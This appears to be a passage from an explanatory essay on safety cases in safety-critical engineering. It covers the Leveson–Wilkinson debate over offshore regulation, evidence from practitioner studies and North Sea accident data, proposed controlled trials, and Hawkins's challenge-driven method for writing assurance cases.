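Norway also had far more regulatory staff per installation than the United States. Leveson counts about 100 Norwegian officials, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, working on compliance and audits for 105 offshore installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Wilkinson agrees that regulators in Britain and Australia seem to have had higher status and pay than those in America. Both sides imply that a safety case regime without a strong regulator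 is a bad idea, so they disagree less than they appear to.

Wilkinson's better argument against relying on rules is that offshore installations vary too much. Leveson's favourite counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and uses no safety cases. But SUBSAFE covers a few classes of vessel with one operator, whereas many companies run oil platforms, and even similar platforms usually differ in design. Tracy White, an engineer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, added that people used to prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why those steps are enough for their project.

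### The claim about accident rates

The most widely noticed claim in Leveson's 2011 paper is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson points out that she gives no source and that published North Sea figures do not support the claim. However, the British figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they can't show what it changed.

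By 2014, Leveson was herself calling it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating. She noted that Britain's good record on workplace safety predates its safety cases by at least a century. She still observed that civil aviation, which has some of the best accident statistics, uses prescriptive rules. But whether aviation lacks safety cases depends on how the term is defined. According to the Military Aviation Authority, manufacturers, maintenance organisations and airlines each make a safety argument for their own part of the work. This division succeeds because commercial flying takes place in stable, well-understood conditions, so aviation's record is weak evidence about oil platforms or hospital wards.

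Researchers at the University of York, which developed GSN, concede part of Leveson's criticism in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that the empirical evidence for safety cases is weak, but they reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also warn that the field could lose its legitimacy without better evidence.

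### Designing safety in from the start

Leveson and Thomas proposed an alternative in 2023. They argue that changing a finished design is so expensive that engineers look for small patches they can defend as safe enough. They would move the effort to the start of design, when a hazard analysis of the whole system, including its operators and managers, would establish what the system must and must not do. Engineers would divide these requirements among the components, choose an architecture that enforces them, and trace each hazard to the part of the design that controls it. After release, they would watch for changes that violate the recorded assumptions.

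Leveson and Thomas offer STPA as one tool for this work, and there is reasonable evidence that it finds dangerous interactions. Much of the rest still needs research. For example, they leave open how regulators should certify future systems that depend heavily on software.

Even if the sepsis tool's vendor and the hospital did all this, the regulator would still have to decide whether the analysis covered the important hazards, whether the requirements were strong enough and whether the ward met them. Each decision needs a claim, evidence and a reason to think the evidence supports the claim. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's argument for the train door already follows the same chain from losses to requirements. Leveson and Thomas's proposal therefore changes when people make the argument and what they use it for, but doesn't remove the need for one.

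Prescriptive regulation also depends on a safety argument. Someone who writes a rule requiring every alert to go to two devices must believe that this makes patients safer. The rule-writer makes that argument once for all applicants, who then only have to comply. This saves a lot of work when the argument is sound and the systems are alike.

The proposal's main advantage is that the argument begins with the design, while the design can still be changed. An argument that begins afterwards often becomes what Tim Kelly, one of GSN's developers, called an "apologetic safety case", in which something doesn't quite work but the author explains why this is acceptable. Proponents of safety cases have also long wanted them to start early. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins quote Bishop and Bloomfield, who wrote in 2000 that work on the safety case should be integral to developing the system. The two camps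 disagree more about whether organisations that must produce an argument will follow good practice than about what good practice is.

### What practitioners report

In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed evidence from published literature and interviews. They identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases. These include the claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification.

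Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this a valuable start but find the claims too broad to test easily. The literature contained very little systematic research, and the interviews recorded what people believed about their own work. Habli and colleagues regard reports on large projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who accepted. These included developers, safety analysts, academic researchers and two assessors from an American certifying agency. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewees then rated the benefits from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important):

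| Benefit | Interviewees who raised it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people communicate about safety | 7 | 3.86 |
| Makes developers think more rigorously about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Fills the gap where no rules exist for a new system | 2 | 3.71 |
| Is easy to understand and engage with | 4 | 3.14 |

Seven people's ratings could produce all four averages, but nine people's could produce none of them, so two people probably skipped the survey. With only seven respondents, one person changing one rating by a point would account for the difference between 3.86 and 3.71. People who agree to an hour's interview about assurance cases may also be more favorable to them than people who decline.

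The comments are more useful than the scores. One analyst said that writing an argument down exposes its assumptions and prompts people to ask whether any evidence supports them. This is a plausible way for an assurance case to improve safety, and researchers could observe it directly. The interviewees' main complaint was that large cases are hard to navigate, and some also worried that manufacturers could leave out inconvenient hazards.

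A 2003 review of the British offshore regime by the consultancy Vectra reported similar benefits. Wilkinson quotes its conclusion that there was good support for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, so its findings do not show how many accidents the regime prevented.

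### Comparing accidents before and after

The most favourable figures come from the North Sea. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents kept happening there before the safety case regime and have since ceased. He cites an estimate by Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, that the savings from avoided accidents were more than twice the regime's total cost, which included expensive engineering work to correct faults the safety cases revealed.

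Those corrections are a credible reason for fewer accidents. However, the savings are the difference between the accidents that happened and those expected from past experience. If that experience includes Piper Alpha, the baseline is unusually bad, and the following years would probably have looked better under any regime.

Rare events also take a long time to count. Suppose a region averages one major accident every ten years. Even if nothing improves, it has a 14% chance of going 20 years without one, and about a 5% chance of going 30. Minor injuries are more common and can be counted sooner, but Wilkinson warns that they don't reliably track the risk of a major disaster. A company can reduce falls on stairs without making a gas explosion any less likely.

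The effect of safety cases is hard to isolate because equipment and management also changed around the time Britain introduced them offshore, and the Health and Safety Executive took over the regulation of offshore safety in 1991. Comparing Britain or Norway with the United States has the same problem, because the countries with safety cases also had far more inspectors per installation. A fall in accidents could be due to the inspectors, the safety cases, or inspectors using the safety cases to challenge operators' reasoning.

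A controlled study could separate these causes, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report a lack of such studies. They sketch one for aircraft software that compares a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the usual documents required by DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines. Researchers would first measure engineers' understanding of how software could contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. They suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for conventional wheel brakes, which engineers already understand well, but might prevent accidents in an aircraft that taxis by itself.

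They admit that this would be expensive, and no company is likely to pay for several kinds of assurance on the same system. Hospitals could run a cheaper trial because late treatment of sepsis is much more common than an air accident. Half of a group of hospitals, chosen at random, could write an assurance case for their sepsis response while the other half spent the same money on extra nursing. This would test whether the assurance case was the better use of the money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prompt assessments from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 sepsis patients in each half. Ten hospitals the size of the invented one would have that many in six months. The true number needed would be higher because patients in the same hospital receive similar care.

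### Writing a case that looks for danger

Hawkins thinks authors can avoid many of these faults by changing how they work. The method he published in 2025 has six stages:

1. Write one level of the argument about how the design controls the risks.
2. Look for serious challenges to that level.
3. Decide how to answer each challenge.
4. Carry out the answers, then return to the first stage for the next level.
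5. Have people who did not write the case review it.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the case.

The repetition matters because a challenge to the first level can change the design before anyone builds further on it. As with defeaters, authors may refute a challenge, or change the system or the argument in response. If the challenge concerns future use, they can also add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor for signs that the challenge is correct.

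Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with an insulin pump. The first level of the argument covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The challenges are that the design document may not match the manufactured pump, that users may modify the pump or not follow the user's guide, and that the list of hazards may be incomplete. Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which is evidence for the last challenge. Hawkins and colleagues therefore add allergy to the list and write a new claim about it.

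Three of these challenges would have exposed faults in the Nimrod case. Comparing the documents with the aircraft would have revealed the missing fire protection. Asking crews how they used the hot-air duct would have corrected the claim that it operated only at engine start. Reviewing past incidents would have shown that fuel was seeping into the fuselage.

Under this method, authors still have to find fault with their own work. In the pump example, the development team dismisses the challenge about modifications because it sees no credible way to modify the pump, and supports this with its own tests. The tests may be sound, but the team wants the challenge to be wrong. It would be safer to let somebody who uses or repairs the system, such as the ground crews at Kinloss in the Nimrod's case, decide whether a challenge has been answered.

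Hawkins leaves validation by independent developers on more complex systems to future work. Researchers could follow the design of the blind comparison between STPA and HAZOP and give two teams the same system, whose hidden flaws have already caused an accident elsewhere. One team would write its safety case in the usual way and the other would use Hawkins's method. The researchers would then count how many of the flaws each team found and how many it would have corrected before the system went into use.
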